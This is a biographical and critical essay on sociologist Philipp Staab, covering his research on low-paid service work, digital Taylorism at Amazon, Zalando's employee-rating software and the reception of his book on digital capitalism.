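# Philipp Staab: his career and his sociology of work and digital capitalism

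## Studies, doctorate and research on low-paid service work (to 2014)

Philipp Staab (born 1983) is a German sociologist of work, economy and technology. He is a professor at Humboldt University of Berlin and at the Einstein Center Digital Future, a Berlin research centre on digitalisation. He is known mainly for his theory of digital capitalism, a form of capitalism shaped by the business practices of the leading internet companies. He first studied the work of cleaners, postal workers and shop staff.

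Staab was born in Nuremberg and studied sociology, political science and psychology in Kassel and at Paris Nanterre University, with no particular career in mind. He credits his second sociology course, "Utopia, Ideology and Revolutionary Violence", with winning him over to the subject, according to Table.Media's portrait *Philipp Staab* (2021). The University of Kassel awarded him his doctorate in 2013. He also worked there at the chair of macrosociology, the study of whole societies, under Heinz Bude, a sociologist known for his books on social exclusion. He still gave the university as his address in a 2018 article. In the Einstein Center Digital Future's profile *Prof. Dr. Philipp Staab*, he calls himself a "sociologist with one foot in political economy" and places his doctoral work between the sociology of work and the analysis of social structure.

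### The Hamburg Institute

By Staab's own account, the Hamburg Institute for Social Research formed him. Jan Philipp Reemtsma founded the private institute in 1984, and it had its own publishing house and journal, *Mittelweg 36*. Looking back in *Digitaler Kapitalismus*, Staab (2022) wrote that it openly encouraged bold, tentative theory and research of public relevance. Its central maxim was that the goal of empirical work is theory. Staab's research group took this to mean that their observations had to connect with an interesting reading of the present, and that they should not shy away from large hypotheses about where a field was heading, even at the risk of being wrong. The service-work study likewise draws a large claim about German society from a small number of firms.

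Staab probably worked in Hamburg from about 2009 until 2014 or 2015. His CV at the Einstein Center lists Hamburg only for 2014, as a member of a research group on future production, but this entry likely covers only his postdoctoral group. In 2022, after three years as a professor in Berlin, he called Hamburg the earliest and longest part of his academic career so far, so he must have spent more than a year there. The Hamburg Institute for Social Research's project page, *The Service Proletariat*, gives January 2009 as the start of the research on service work, and Staab published on the subject in the institute's journal in 2010. His next post, at another institute, dates from 2016. The service-work project was based in Hamburg, but his doctorate came from Kassel. He and the sociologist Oliver Nachtwey first used the term digital capitalism in Hamburg in 2014.

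### The question of a service proletariat

For much of the twentieth century, social scientists expected good things of service work. The sociologist Friederike Bahl, Staab's partner in the Hamburg project, recounts this history in her own book from the study, *Lebensmodelle in der Dienstleistungsgesellschaft*. The French economist Jean Fourastié saw the move from industry to services as the great hope of the century. He reasoned that a service is produced together with the customer. A hairdresser needs the client in the chair, so a salon cannot save labour the way a factory can, and growing demand for services has to mean more jobs. The American sociologist Daniel Bell later added that these jobs would be clean and more mental than manual.

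In 1993, the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen suggested that a service proletariat might form at the bottom of the service economy, a class of low-paid workers with little chance of leaving their position. Low pay alone would not prove that such a class exists. There would also have to be social closure, meaning that workers, and perhaps their children, get stuck in these jobs.

German researchers call these jobs, which include cleaning, delivery and shop work, "simple services". "Simple" refers to the entry requirements, not to how hard the work is. Many of the occupations have a formal apprenticeship, but employers do not ask for the certificate. The sector therefore takes in people with little schooling, those whose industrial jobs have disappeared and those whose qualifications have lost their value. Bahl and Staab (2015), in *Die Proletarisierung der Dienstleistungsarbeit*, compare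 it with unskilled industrial work, using figures from the sociologist Daniel Oesch. The two segments are about the same size, at 13.9% and 12% of the workforce. But 39% of the industrial workers belong to a union, compared with 18% of the service workers, and most such service firms have no works council. Men make up 80% of the industrial group, while women make up 62% of the service group.

The welfare state, on the other hand, is deeply involved in the sector. Stricter rules on which jobs the unemployed must accept supply it with labour, and benefits top up wages that are often too low to live on, even for full-time work. Low wages also lead to low pensions. These conditions explain why simple service work is a poor position to be in, but not what keeps people there, which is the question Bahl and Staab set out to answer.

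They used three yardsticks from the older German sociology of industry rather than following careers. That field had argued for decades over whether factory work was turning workers into proletarians, and it looked at what happens to the content of the work, how power operates in the workplace, and how workers picture society and its future. Esping-Andersen's criterion concerns movement between classes, whereas these yardsticks concern the forces that might prevent such movement.

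Between 2009 and 2012 the project collected 68 interviews, 26 workplace observations, 28 observations in private settings and three group discussions. It centred on ten company case studies: three in retail, two in post and parcel delivery, two in cleaning and building services and, for contrast, three in care. The four regions were in the north, centre and south of western Germany. Bahl and Staab picked cases that differed as much as possible rather than aiming for a representative sample. They reasoned that a pattern found in a shop, a parcel depot and a cleaning crew is unlikely to be specific to one trade. That is a fair argument that a mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how many workers the mechanism affects. The study also leaves out eastern Germany, where they expected the risk of staying stuck to be greater.

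### How employers rationalise a shop

Rationalisation means reorganising work to get more output for less cost, whether by using machines or by changing tasks, staffing and control. In simple services it mostly happened without machines. The clearest example in the study is a discount shop of about 100 square metres that two employees can run on a normal day. One sorts all the stock in the storeroom, while the other looks after the entire sales floor, including the till.

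To make this possible, the employer first standardises the work by removing whatever is complicated, which in a shop is advising customers. In the supermarkets and discount clothing shops that Bahl and Staab describe, this is not part of the job, and customers serve themselves. The employer then universalises the remaining tasks, so that the same person arranges the fruit, works the till and fills the shelves. This reduces the number of staff needed. It also lowers wages, because employers argue that the collectively agreed rate for a cashier does not apply to someone who is at the till only some of the time. Finally, the employer intensifies the work by fitting more tasks into each hour. Shop staff dreaded outside inspections because they knew that so few people could not keep a shop in the required state.

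Other trades relied mainly on other measures. Delivery firms standardised their routes so that any driver could take any of them, then increased the volume of deliveries. In one firm, according to a works council member, an ordinary local letter could take up to six days. Cleaning companies switched to cleaning "as needed". Window cleaning, which belongs in a higher pay group, disappeared from the official job description, but ordinary cleaners did it on the side at the lower rate. Delivery workers and cleaners described being able to botch a job unnoticed as a core skill. In a hospital service company the results were dangerous. Cleaners injured themselves on used surgical material that nobody had taught them to handle, and the hospital complained that certain rooms were not sterile.

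Fourastié thought the presence of the customer would protect service work from rationalisation. His argument looks weak given these findings, because the firms in the study took the customer out of the work. Deskilling only partly describes the outcome for employees. Formal requirements fall, but actual demands rise because each person has to manage more kinds of task, and nobody can turn this extra competence into better pay.

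Care work did not fit the pattern, because the job was becoming more complex in the two nursing homes run by welfare associations and the one private care company, through new medical technology and growing documentation duties. Bahl and Staab concluded that care, judged by the content of the work, is not one of the simple services. Although this arguably makes the finding partly a matter of definition, since a trade that does not show the pattern is excluded from the category, they had chosen care as a contrast from the start, and it shows at least that low-prestige service work need not develop as it did in discount shops.

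### Foremen, favourites and cliques

An assembly line sets the pace and shows at once who falls behind, but nothing similar controlled the work of a cleaner alone in an office block at night. Employers who cut staff and raised the workload therefore found it increasingly hard to control the work. They left this problem to the foreman, the branch manager or the head of the depot, who typically supervised between five and twenty people. Management cared about results, above all about avoiding customer complaints, and let these supervisors choose their methods.

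Many foremen could not cope and passed some of their power to selected workers. Sometimes they gave it to individual favourites, who acted as unofficial deputies and informers. Sometimes they let a team organise itself, which could produce solidarity but more often produced a clique based on sex, ethnic or regional origin, or education. The selected workers got small benefits such as regular hours, an extra cigarette break and some protection from the worst of the workload, but much of the reward was the power itself. Because no job title backed it up, they had to keep displaying it, for instance by humiliating a colleague in front of others.

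Staab (2014) developed this further in *Metamorphosen der Fabriksozialisation* by comparing service work with factory work. Assembly-line work was hard, but it made workers depend on one another, and when the line stopped, everyone was on strike. He points out that service workers share a workplace but don't depend on one another. Each shop assistant has her own area and each postman his own round, so if one fails, the others can carry on as before. Staab calls such workforces "impossible groups".

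The American economist Richard Edwards, on whom Staab draws, had found that the naked power of foremen in early factories provoked revolt, including the Pullman strike of 1894. Staab argues that much the same power does not provoke revolt among cleaners because workers direct their anger at one another. One postman told him about a colleague who had mocked him in front of others for breaking off his round and who, he suspected, also reported to the depot manager. The postman was furious with the colleague but did not mention the manager's right to control him. Workers do resist, but alone. They botch the work, call in sick when the heavy cleaning is due, steal materials (sometimes ones they have no use for) or leave for a job that is only slightly better.

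From this comparison, Staab concludes that the way the work is organised could plausibly cause the absence of unions, but he does not claim that it does. His caution is justified, because he observed service work first-hand and relied for factory work on classic studies, many of them about the most successful period of the labour movement. Service workers also strike, and Bahl and Staab themselves mention Amazon and the German building cleaners' strike of 2009.

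### A future nobody can picture

In 1953 and 1954, a group around the sociologists Heinrich Popitz and Hans Paul Bahrdt interviewed 600 steelworkers and asked them, among other things, what the world would look like in 50 years. The steelworkers had largely given up on socialism, but they talked about flights to the moon, better housing and helicopter rotors worn on the back. Bahl and Staab asked service workers the same question. One postman answered "Broken" and did not expect much else to change. A building cleaner hoped for mass demonstrations but said there would be none because everyone was afraid for their job.

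These two sets of answers are almost sixty years apart, and society as a whole had lost much of its faith in progress by the time of the second. Bahl and Staab raise this objection themselves and use the care workers to help answer it. Care workers were also gloomy about the world, if less apocalyptic, but not about their own lives. They could imagine running a ward or training for new duties. Surveys also usually find that people rate their own prospects above the world's. Among cleaners, postal workers and shop staff, this difference had largely disappeared. When they did imagine a better life, it was an escape, such as a restaurant in Thailand. Another postman, asked where he saw himself in 20 years, mentioned a lottery win and a farm in Mecklenburg, then said he would probably be in the firm, with seven years to go until his pension.

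With only three care companies, the contrast can only suggest that the hopelessness comes from the job rather than the general mood of the time. Bahl and Staab argue that a bad position becomes lasting because people who see no realistic way up are less likely to look for one.

### The doctoral book

The two researchers divided the material between them. Bahl wrote about how service workers see their lives and society, and Staab wrote about power at work. Staab's book, *Macht und Herrschaft in der Servicewelt* ("Power and Domination in the Service World", 2014), is nearly 400 pages long and overlaps in part with his dissertation. The institute's own press published both books. Mayer-Ahuja (2014) reviewed Staab's in the journal *Neue Politische Literatur*, and the online journal *Soziopolis* (2015) also published a review.

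Staab and Bahl give similar answers to the question of whether there is a service proletariat. Bahl heads her conclusion "proletarity without proletariat". Staab argues that service workers are in the position of proletarians but do not form a class that acts together. He compares them with the day labourers of early industry, who lived near subsistence level, had few legal guarantees and moved on whenever someone offered a little more.

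The question remains open by Esping-Andersen's own test. Staab observed enormous turnover in these firms, and the test depends on where the people who leave go next. If they move from a cleaning company to a supermarket and then to a parcel depot, the segment is closed and Esping-Andersen's proletariat exists, but if many of them end up in an office or a skilled trade, it does not. Interviews at ten companies cannot settle this, because the people who got out are no longer there to interview. Bahl and Staab say their thesis needs sharper evidence on movement between segments of the labour market and on inheritance from parents to children.

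## Digital work and the collaboration with Oliver Nachtwey (2014–2019)

After his doctorate, Staab wanted a subject that would interest him for longer than a single project. He worked at the Hamburg Institute from 2008 to 2016 and led a project there called "Digital Capitalism", according to the author note in Staab and Geschke's *Ratings als arbeitspolitisches Konfliktfeld* (2020), a study of employee ratings at the fashion retailer Zalando.

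The term "digital capitalism" came up while Staab, Oliver Nachtwey and Martin Bauer, then the editor of *Mittelweg 36*, were planning an issue of the journal. They needed a name that would cover everything that interested them about digitalisation. Few German sociologists worked on the subject at the time, and the public debate was mostly about "Industry 4.0", the networked factory. Staab thinks it was Nachtwey who called out the term. He dates the issue to 2014, but his bibliography lists it as the sixth issue of 2015. The planning may have begun in 2014.

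The American historian Dan Schiller had already used the term as the title of his 1999 book *Digital Capitalism*, and Staab credits him with the first ambitious study under that title. Schiller used the term to oppose the fashionable talk of a "New Economy" and insisted that capital remained at the centre of the system. Staab uses the history of digital technology as a starting point for a theory of where the economy might be heading.

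Nachtwey received his doctorate in Göttingen in 2008, was a visiting professor in Darmstadt in 2016 and later moved to the University of Basel, where he works on social structure. By Staab's account, their research soon went in different directions. Nachtwey studied, among other things, the beliefs of Silicon Valley, especially the idea that technology can solve social problems. Staab turned to finance, the control of work and, later, the state. They still wrote together occasionally, most recently in 2020 on the production model of digital capitalism.

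Their first joint article, "Die Avantgarde des digitalen Kapitalismus" (2015), treats leading internet companies such as Google, Apple and Amazon as an avant-garde whose practices show where other companies are going. Much of Staab's later work relies on this assumption. It is reasonable because these firms supply the basic technology that others use, have enormous sums to spend, and keep entering new trades, from retail to heating controls. Studying these firms is a sensible way to find new practices early, but it cannot show how far those practices will spread.

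### False promises of growth

In *Falsche Versprechen* ("False Promises"), a short book published by the institute's press, Staab (2016) asked whether digital technology could bring back economic growth. McKinsey predicted that networked devices could add up to 11 trillion dollars worldwide by 2025, and a German study forecast an extra 78 billion euros in six industries. Such forecasts were welcome because growth in the large rich economies had been weak for decades.

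Staab attributes this weakness to insufficient demand. During the post-war boom, mass production and mass consumption grew together. From the late 1960s, productivity rose faster than demand, which he calls the "consumption problem". Governments and companies responded with debt and exports. Exports can help a single country, but the demand it gains is lost elsewhere.

He therefore doubted that smarter factories would be enough. A factory that makes more goods with less labour adds to growth only if someone buys the goods. In Germany and the United States, real wages had often stagnated or fallen even in good years, and richer households tend to invest extra income instead of spending it. Saving on labour may thus weaken the demand that growth depends on.

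The leading companies responded instead by rationalising consumption. Online shops reach people who have money but no time to go shopping. Faster delivery and shopping apps remove further obstacles, so people can buy things almost anywhere.

Staab's best example is the car. A traditional carmaker earns money when it sells the vehicle. Google wanted to build a car mainly for the data its users would produce, and Daimler and BMW were already investing in car-sharing and digital cockpits. Companies would be able to make online offers to future passengers throughout the journey. The car would become "a kind of smartphone on four wheels", and the services sold through it would matter more than the sale of the car.

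Companies subsidise consumption in the hope that people will keep buying once the subsidies end, but they also save on labour and push down the wages people would need to keep buying. Staab called this the consumption dilemma of digital capitalism in *Unsichere Arbeit*, a 2018 interview in the social-work journal TUP. He said that if the whole economy worked this way, it could not last.

The dilemma is conditional, because Staab deliberately treated digital capitalism as a closed model and left out debt and exports, although both were still generating demand. He also said in the interview that digital capitalism was not yet the dominant way of producing. The dilemma is a convincing objection to the idea that every company could copy Amazon or Uber and the economy would grow as a result. It is much weaker as a prediction, because a real economy has other sources of demand.

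### Control at Amazon

In 2016 Staab moved to the Institute for the History and Future of Work in Berlin, where he became a permanent fellow the following year. Shortly after the move, Staab and Nachtwey's *Market and Labour Control in Digital Capitalism* (2016) challenged two popular books, by the American writer Jeremy Rifkin and the British journalist Paul Mason, that predicted the end of capitalism. Rifkin and Mason had argued that because an extra copy of a digital product costs almost nothing, competition would drive prices towards zero, profits would disappear, and people would increasingly make things for one another outside companies.

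Staab and Nachtwey argue that the same fact, that digital copies cost almost nothing to make, leads to monopoly. The company with the most customers can spread its development costs most thinly and undercut its competitors. Many digital services also become more useful as more people join. Companies then make it hard for customers to leave. Amazon's Kindle, for instance, ties together the company's shop, its software and the customer's stored data.

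As these companies expand, they start to offer the same things. Google began with search and Amazon with books, but both now sell cloud storage and home technology. The article explains the resulting competition using the theory of monopoly capital developed by the American Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy. In their theory, a few large corporations can keep prices high and compete by cutting costs. Since labour is a cost, this competition leads to tighter control of work.

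Amazon's warehouses are the main evidence. A hand scanner shows each worker the shortest route to the next item. It also records workers' locations and how many items they handle, so managers can compare them and use the figures in performance reviews. Union officials put the training time at three to five hours, which makes workers easy to replace. At some sites, temporary staff outnumbered regular employees before Christmas.

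Staab and Nachtwey call this digital Taylorism, after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke industrial work down into prescribed steps. Staab saw it as a clear break from the cleaning and delivery work he had observed, where control depended on a foreman. Parcel firms already had GPS data on their drivers, but somebody had to decide to look at it, whereas the warehouse software both gives the instructions and checks the result.

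The article describes a second change in who counts as a member of a company. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, about half a million people in 190 countries were doing jobs such as captioning photographs for a few cents each. In older forms of insecure work, the self-employed usually had no security but also no boss watching them, while temporary staff had a boss and at least some of the firm's protection. According to Staab and Nachtwey, "contingent" digital workers are controlled by a company but don't have the protection of belonging to it.

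The case study relies largely on press reports, a journalist's history of Amazon and information from union officials. These sources are enough to show that the company monitored its warehouse staff closely. The claim that profits depend mainly on such control is harder to accept, partly because Amazon also earns money from renting out computing power, which does not depend on warehouse workers. According to the article, this cloud business had an operating income of 718 million dollars in the second quarter of 2016, slightly more than Amazon's North American retail business. This objection does not undermine the argument against Rifkin and Mason, which only requires that digital companies can make profits and still need labour.

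### Venture capital and wages

Amazon went without large profits for most of its history in order to grow. Many younger companies do the same with venture capital, money invested in risky firms in return for a share of them. Staab published an article on the subject in 2018, "Exit-Kapitalismus revisited". The "exit" is when investors sell their share. Staab told the Einstein Center Digital Future that he used case studies to find out whether this kind of financing affects the quality of work.

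Staab explained in the TUP interview that investors accept losses for years so that a company can offer low prices and win customers, but in the end they want their money back. He argued that they get it through lower wages and more competition between workers. Uber has to be cheaper than an ordinary taxi, and it manages this mainly by paying drivers less. He also said that Helpling, an online agency for cleaners, kept 50% of the price of short bookings in Germany.

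The mechanism is plausible for companies whose main cost is labour, but investors have other ways to recover their money. A company that has driven out its rivals can raise prices, and an investor who sells at the right moment profits even if the company never does. Staab expected a crisis to start when investors noticed that companies such as Netflix, Uber and Airbnb were overvalued, probably long before falling wages hurt demand.

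Staab was a research associate in Kassel from 2017 to 2019. During that time he also held two other temporary posts. In 2018 he was a guest researcher in the globalisation, work and production group at the WZB, a large social science research centre in Berlin, and in 2018 and 2019 he was acting professor of technology studies at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland.

### Ratings at Zalando

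Staab and the sociologist Simon Schaupp studied algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, rate or monitor workers. They wrote one article on it with Eva-Maria Raffetseder in 2017 and another on their own in 2018. In the second, they treat the commercial internet as a model for digital work. An online marketplace has to control sellers it does not employ, and it does so largely through customer ratings. Companies can then use the same tools on their own staff.

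Staab and Sascha-Christopher Geschke, then a social science student in Berlin, studied Zalando's software Zonar for the Hans Böckler Foundation, a research body close to the German trade unions. They interviewed ten employees for about an hour each and held two group discussions, with five and eight participants. They also analysed training material and consulted legal experts, but Zalando's managers did not take part.

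The researchers estimated that about 2,000 office employees in Berlin used Zonar. Employees could rate colleagues at any time, and had a formal review once or twice a year. For this review, each employee nominated colleagues as raters, subject to the supervisor's approval. The raters gave stars and written comments, which could take one to three hours per person. The supervisor chose what to use and wrote a summary. A committee then classed the employee as a low, good or top performer, which affected pay and promotion.

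Many people gave friendly ratings or nominated colleagues who liked them. The second version of the software made this harder. Anyone who named three strengths also had to name three weaknesses, and no weakness could score higher than the lowest-rated strength. One top performer described being pressed to give a colleague a bad rating and being reminded that they would surely like to be a top performer again. Employees spoke of stress and mistrust, and some compared the system to the Stasi, the East German secret police. Others valued the praise, and some thought that supervisors now understood their work better.

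Staab and Geschke concluded that Zonar probably failed to make people more productive but succeeded in holding down wages. Their evidence on wages is mixed. Forcing everyone to list weaknesses lowers all the scores, but this alone does not cut anyone's pay, because the company sets the score thresholds. The stronger evidence is that, according to their information, only 2 to 3% of staff in some departments were top performers, while the large middle group received no more than compensation for inflation. The study has no payroll data to confirm this.

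Zalando rejected the findings in *Our Statement on the Hans Böckler Foundation Study* (2019). It objected that ten people were only 0.2% of the 5,000 employees eligible for Zonar. It also said that average pay rises in 2018 and 2019 were well above the German average of 3.1%, and that managers and a committee made the decisions rather than software alone. The company said it had declined to take part because the study was not neutral.

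The complaint about the sample is fair with regard to staff mood, since ten interviews cannot show how many employees felt watched. Staab and Geschke themselves called the study exploratory. But the software's rules do not depend on how many people are interviewed. The pay figure is an average for the whole company, so it does not show what the middle group in the Berlin offices received. Zalando's point about the committee is a good one and matches the study's own description. Zonar collected and ordered the judgements, but people still made the decisions.

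Zalando also went to court. In March 2020 a Hamburg court barred the researchers from repeating that they had found no sign of works council involvement, because the works council of a logistics subsidiary in Erfurt had approved the software. They removed the statement and left the rest of the study unchanged. The study had also prompted Berlin's data protection authority to investigate, according to its *Abschlussvermerk zu „ZONAR“, dem 360-Grad Feedbacktool von Zalando* (2020). The authority made Zalando change the software but imposed no penalty, as Schulte (2021) reported in *Zalando has apparently changed its controversial human resources software*.

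## The book Digitaler Kapitalismus and its critics (from 2019)

Staab brought together his research on internet companies, venture capital and work in *Digitaler Kapitalismus*, which Suhrkamp published in late autumn 2019. The subtitle is "Markt und Herrschaft in der Ökonomie der Unknappheit" (roughly, "market and domination in the economy of non-scarcity"). In *Einführung*, Staab (2022) called the book an interim report on about five years of empirical research. He relied mostly on research literature, documents and statistics. Ziegler (2020), reviewing the book in the journal *WSI-Mitteilungen*, also lists interviews in the Berlin start-up scene and one conversation in Palo Alto with a former employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics.

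In the book's introduction, Staab asks what makes digital capitalism more than capitalism with computers. Dan Schiller had traced the spread of digital technology into nearly every industry. Staab does not dispute this history, but he argues that the presence of chips in cars and washing machines does not explain how an economy works. Peetz (2024), in *Kapitalismus, digital*, recalls a similar complaint from the communication scholar Jonathan Pace, that people use the term for so many things that it confuses more than it clarifies. Staab therefore looks for an "analytical core" and finds it in the commercial internet, where a few companies have placed themselves between buyers and sellers.

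Staab took his method from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who advised anyone trying to understand industrial strategy to watch the companies that introduce new goods or reorganise an industry. He isolates one business model, supposes that it spreads, and works out what would follow. He calls the result a "theory in the conditional" and adds that publishing such a scenario can make it less likely, because people react to it. That is honest, but it also makes the forecast very hard to refute, because if the model never spreads, he can always say that people's reactions prevented it. His account of how the leading companies earn their money today is easier to check.

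### The state, finance and the rise of digital firms

The book's account starts with the problem from *Falsche Versprechen*, overproduction since the 1970s, and the hope that digital technology would renew growth. The state paid for risky basic research, including the military-funded ARPANET, from which the internet grew, and bought many of the young industry's products. In the 1980s and 1990s it also reordered the telecommunications markets in a way that allowed today's leading companies to rise.

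Staab thinks all this would have produced only a "digitalised" capitalism, in which companies use computers to do their old business more cheaply. The new way of making a profit came from the link with finance. Financial firms bought complex digital products, such as systems for high-frequency trading, and venture capital paid for the start-ups. According to Ziegler's summary, digital companies also adopted the strategies of finance, such as growing at any price to shut out rivals and letting algorithms organise a market. In Nowak's interview *»Produktive soziale Konflikte«* (2019), Staab explained that Google, Apple and Amazon reached their present size after the dot-com crash of 2000, when many competitors were gone but the infrastructure of the boom years remained.

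Staab reads Schiller as treating the American state and American technology companies as a unit. He concludes from this history that they no longer are one, because private venture capital now matters more than public money and governments can hardly steer it. Foreign investors, for example, own large parts of almost all the leading Chinese internet companies. The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer (2021) argues in *Digitalisierung als Distributivkraft* that Schiller never assumed such a unit and that Staab brushes aside the close cooperation between internet companies and intelligence agencies. She has a point. Staab's evidence shows that states are no longer these companies' main source of money, but a state can have power over a company without being its main investor. His own introduction describes how China blocked Facebook and how Washington stopped foreign takeovers.

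### Why free copies lead to owned markets

"Unknappheit" is an unusual word in German too. Suhrkamp translates it as "superabundance" in *Markets and Power in Digital Capitalism*, though "non-scarcity" is closer. The term refers to goods such as music files, e-books, software and video games. Developing a game may cost millions, but an additional copy costs almost nothing.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to sell the game. Economic sociologists usually describe markets as places where people exchange scarce things, and nobody needs to pay for something that everyone can copy. Rifkin and Mason therefore expected profits to disappear, while Staab expected companies to create scarcity by controlling access. A song can exist in unlimited copies and still be available only to people with an account. A company that controls the place where customers find songs, games and programs can charge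 for all of them, including those it did not make.

Staab's second reason is saturated demand, which allows a platform to charge producers for finding them buyers.

The economist Diane Coyle doubts the premise about demand. In her review for the Financial Times, *Markets and Power in Digital Capitalism*, she writes that Staab seems to believe everybody had all they needed by the 1970s, which is not how she remembers the decade. The economic shocks of the time seem to her a simpler explanation for weak sales. The sociologists Klaus Kraemer and Jakob Gasser question the other premise. In *Politische Ökonomie ohne Soziologie?* (2022), they argue that digital goods sell only once people have given them a meaning, so the ones in demand are not abundant. This does not really refute Staab's point, since a popular song is as cheap to copy as an unpopular one.

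A more serious limit is that many goods sold online are physical, and every iron on Amazon costs money to make. Non-scarcity explains app stores and streaming well, but Amazon's position in retail has more to do with its size and with how buyers and sellers attract one another.

### What a proprietary market is

A proprietary market is one owned by a private company, which sets the rules and takes a share of the trade between others. Older monopolists were producers who dominated a market, whereas Staab describes the leading internet companies as markets "in which producers operate".

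He names four forms of control. Information control means that only the owner sees the data for the whole market. Access control means that the owner decides who may sell there and which offers customers see. Price control lets the owner influence prices, and performance control lets it set the standards that goods and services must meet. Staab (2022), in *Aspektkapitalismen*, treats information control as the basis of the other three. He also uses it to explain how Google differs from a flea market, whose organiser chooses the stallholders and charges them for their pitches but does not know what each visitor looked at.

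App developers pay the charge as a commission to the app store. Other companies pay for advertising, which Staab also counts as an entrance fee, because a business that customers never see is not really in the market.

In an invented example, a trader buys a coffee machine for €70 and sells it for €100 on a marketplace with a 15% fee. The trader and the marketplace owner each make €15. Then a rival with the same costs offers the machine for €90 and wins the next customer. The rival makes €6.50, the first trader makes nothing, and the owner still gets €13.50. The profit on the sale has fallen by more than half, but the fee has fallen by only a tenth. If the lower price raises sales from eight machines to nine, the owner earns slightly more (€121.50 instead of €120), while the traders' combined profit falls from €120 to €58.50. The owner earns a fee whichever trader makes the sale, and has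 good reason to keep them competing.

The example leaves out the cost of running the marketplace. Staab writes that the leading companies tend to earn their income without any effort of their own, and Ziegler objects that this hardly does justice to the workload in technology companies. The objection is fair, but traders have to pay the fee whether or not the owner deserves it.

Staab reserves the term for the largest companies, which he calls meta-platforms because smaller platforms depend on them. A taxi app, for instance, reaches its passengers through an app store. Few customers leave the meta-platforms; about 90% of smartphone users stay with their operating system.

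Staab calls all this the digital production model, the subject of his 2020 article with Nachtwey. The term comes from regulation theory, a French school of economics that divides the history of capitalism into phases with different ways of producing and making profits. In Staab's version, producers dominated markets in the post-war decades, consumers dominated them in the following period, and traders dominate them in digital capitalism. He concedes that "distribution model" would be more accurate, since the leading companies try to make their profits independent of production.

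### Privatised mercantilism and inequality

Staab compares this system to mercantilism, the economic policy of early modern European states, which gave companies such as the East India Company exclusive trading rights. These companies profited more from controlling trade than from producing goods. The state used part of the gains to build up a competitive economy at home, though the colonies had no share in this. The owners of today's markets keep the gains for themselves, so Staab calls their mercantilism "privatised".

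He expects it to widen inequality. Internet companies build on publicly funded research and pay little tax. Their financing creates risks that can spread to others. Market fees move income from producers to owners. In the example above, raising the fee from 15% to 20% would cut the first trader's profit on a €100 sale from €15 to €10, and the trader might try to recover the money by paying the packers less.

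Employers also copy the platforms' methods of control, as Staab and Schaupp had argued in 2018. In a 2022 presentation, Staab matched each form of market control with a form of algorithmic management:

| Control | Over traders | Over workers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The owner alone sees the market's data | Software tracks the work |
| Access | The owner decides who may sell | Ratings help to exclude people |
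| Price | The owner influences prices | Scores help to hold down pay |
| Performance | The owner sets standards | Managers know more than workers and can demand more |

The study of ratings at Zalando fits this parallel well, but Ziegler finds the chapter on work short and anecdotal. It covers platform jobs, sales software and Berlin start-ups, with little on established companies or the leading companies' own staff.

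Staab attributes the lack of resistance to what he calls a blocked conflict. The same people who are under pressure as workers enjoy cheap or free services as consumers, so they have no clear opponent. Ziegler points to protests that this explanation misses, such as the walkout at Google and a campaign by Chinese programmers against working from nine to nine, six days a week. In both cases employees turned against their own company, so the conflict is less blocked in the technology industry than Staab suggests.

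In the last chapter, Staab expects the state to return as a protector of democratic debate and as an entrepreneur in technology. He contrasts an American model, in which companies sell people opportunities in life as services, with a Chinese one, in which the state grants privileges for good conduct. For Europe, he hopes for a digital society based on citizens' rights. He later admitted that he had treated the state far too briefly, and he made it the subject of his next research projects.

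### Old monopolies and new ones

In 2022 the sociological theory journal *Zeitschrift für Theoretische Soziologie* published a forum on the book with three commentaries and a reply by Staab. The commentators all question how much of what the book describes is new. In *»Digitaler Kapitalismus« – der Generalschlüssel für die Kernprobleme heutiger Gesellschaften?* (2022), the Bremen sociologist Uwe Schimank sees platforms as brokers, which are already familiar from housing and marriage. Kraemer and Gasser point out that Max Weber had already described how groups reserve market opportunities for themselves. In *Auf der Suche nach dem analytischen Kern* (2022), Franziska Cooiman, who later joined Staab's staff at Humboldt University, argues that his definition fits a department store just as well.

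Staab replies that he never called monopolies new, since he had compared them to mercantilism himself, but he admits that he used the word "new" too often. He emphasizes the scale that cheap copying and network effects make possible, because it explains why Google is more powerful than the supermarket chain Lidl. This answers the objection, because a broker whom almost nobody can avoid has a different kind of power from one among many, even if both earn commissions.

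### How far the power reaches

Schimank questions whether all companies have to use these brokers. He accepts that small firms must put up with a lot, but he doubts that anyone could blackmail Boeing or Volkswagen. Drawing on the sociologist Ulrich Dolata, he notes that platforms account for only a few per cent of employment and value added. He also doubts that their fees are high enough to push down wages across the economy.

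Staab answers that he described a rising model, not a dominant one. He calls it a capitalism within capitalism, as industrial capitalism once was. He expects mixed forms for large manufacturers. Volkswagen, for example, might control its suppliers through an industrial cloud while Amazon controls the market for the software in it. He calls this pure speculation. He is more cautious about wages than in the book, where he wrote of a radicalisation of inequality. In *Einführung* he says it would be wrong to see platforms as the main source of wage pressure today. The correction is sensible, but he doesn't give the figures Schimank had asked for on fees as a share of producers' costs.

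Cooiman illustrates the problem with an iron. A customer can buy one from Amazon, from another online shop or in a store in town, and the manufacturer has a similar choice of where to sell it. She also notes that cloud computing brings in more than half of Amazon's profits. Amazon competes with Microsoft, Google and others for this business and could run it without its online shop.

Staab replies that a few large competitors are compatible with Schumpeter's idea of monopoly and that customers rarely switch. Companies that store their data and software with Amazon would find it expensive to leave, and even Netflix depends on Amazon's cloud. His point about switching is convincing for smartphones and cloud services, but he does not respond to the example of an iron, which customers can buy elsewhere in a few minutes. The Netflix case also fits his concept poorly, because Amazon rents computers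 to Netflix but does not decide which films Netflix may offer or what viewers pay.

Cooiman would put intellectual property, rather than market ownership, at the centre of the analysis. She argues that patents and similar rights secure the income of the large platforms, as they do in the pharmaceutical industry. Staab objects that Google and Amazon earn only a small part of their profits from licences. His objection does not settle the question, because a company can use a patent to keep rivals out without licensing it. Staab accepts that he could have included property law in his analysis, and he welcomes her proposal to study rentiers, meaning people and companies that live on what they own.

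Schimank mainly objects to treating digital capitalism as a general explanation of society. He goes through five large problems of Western societies, from conflicts over inequality to climate change, and asks whether each would be fundamentally different without digital technology. He thinks this is possible only for individualisation, the way people form an identity of their own, and even there he suspects digital media in general rather than capitalism. Staab concedes much of this when he replies that his model is not yet dominant. The book is stronger as a theory of a particular kind of business than as a theory of society.

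### Labour, value and culture

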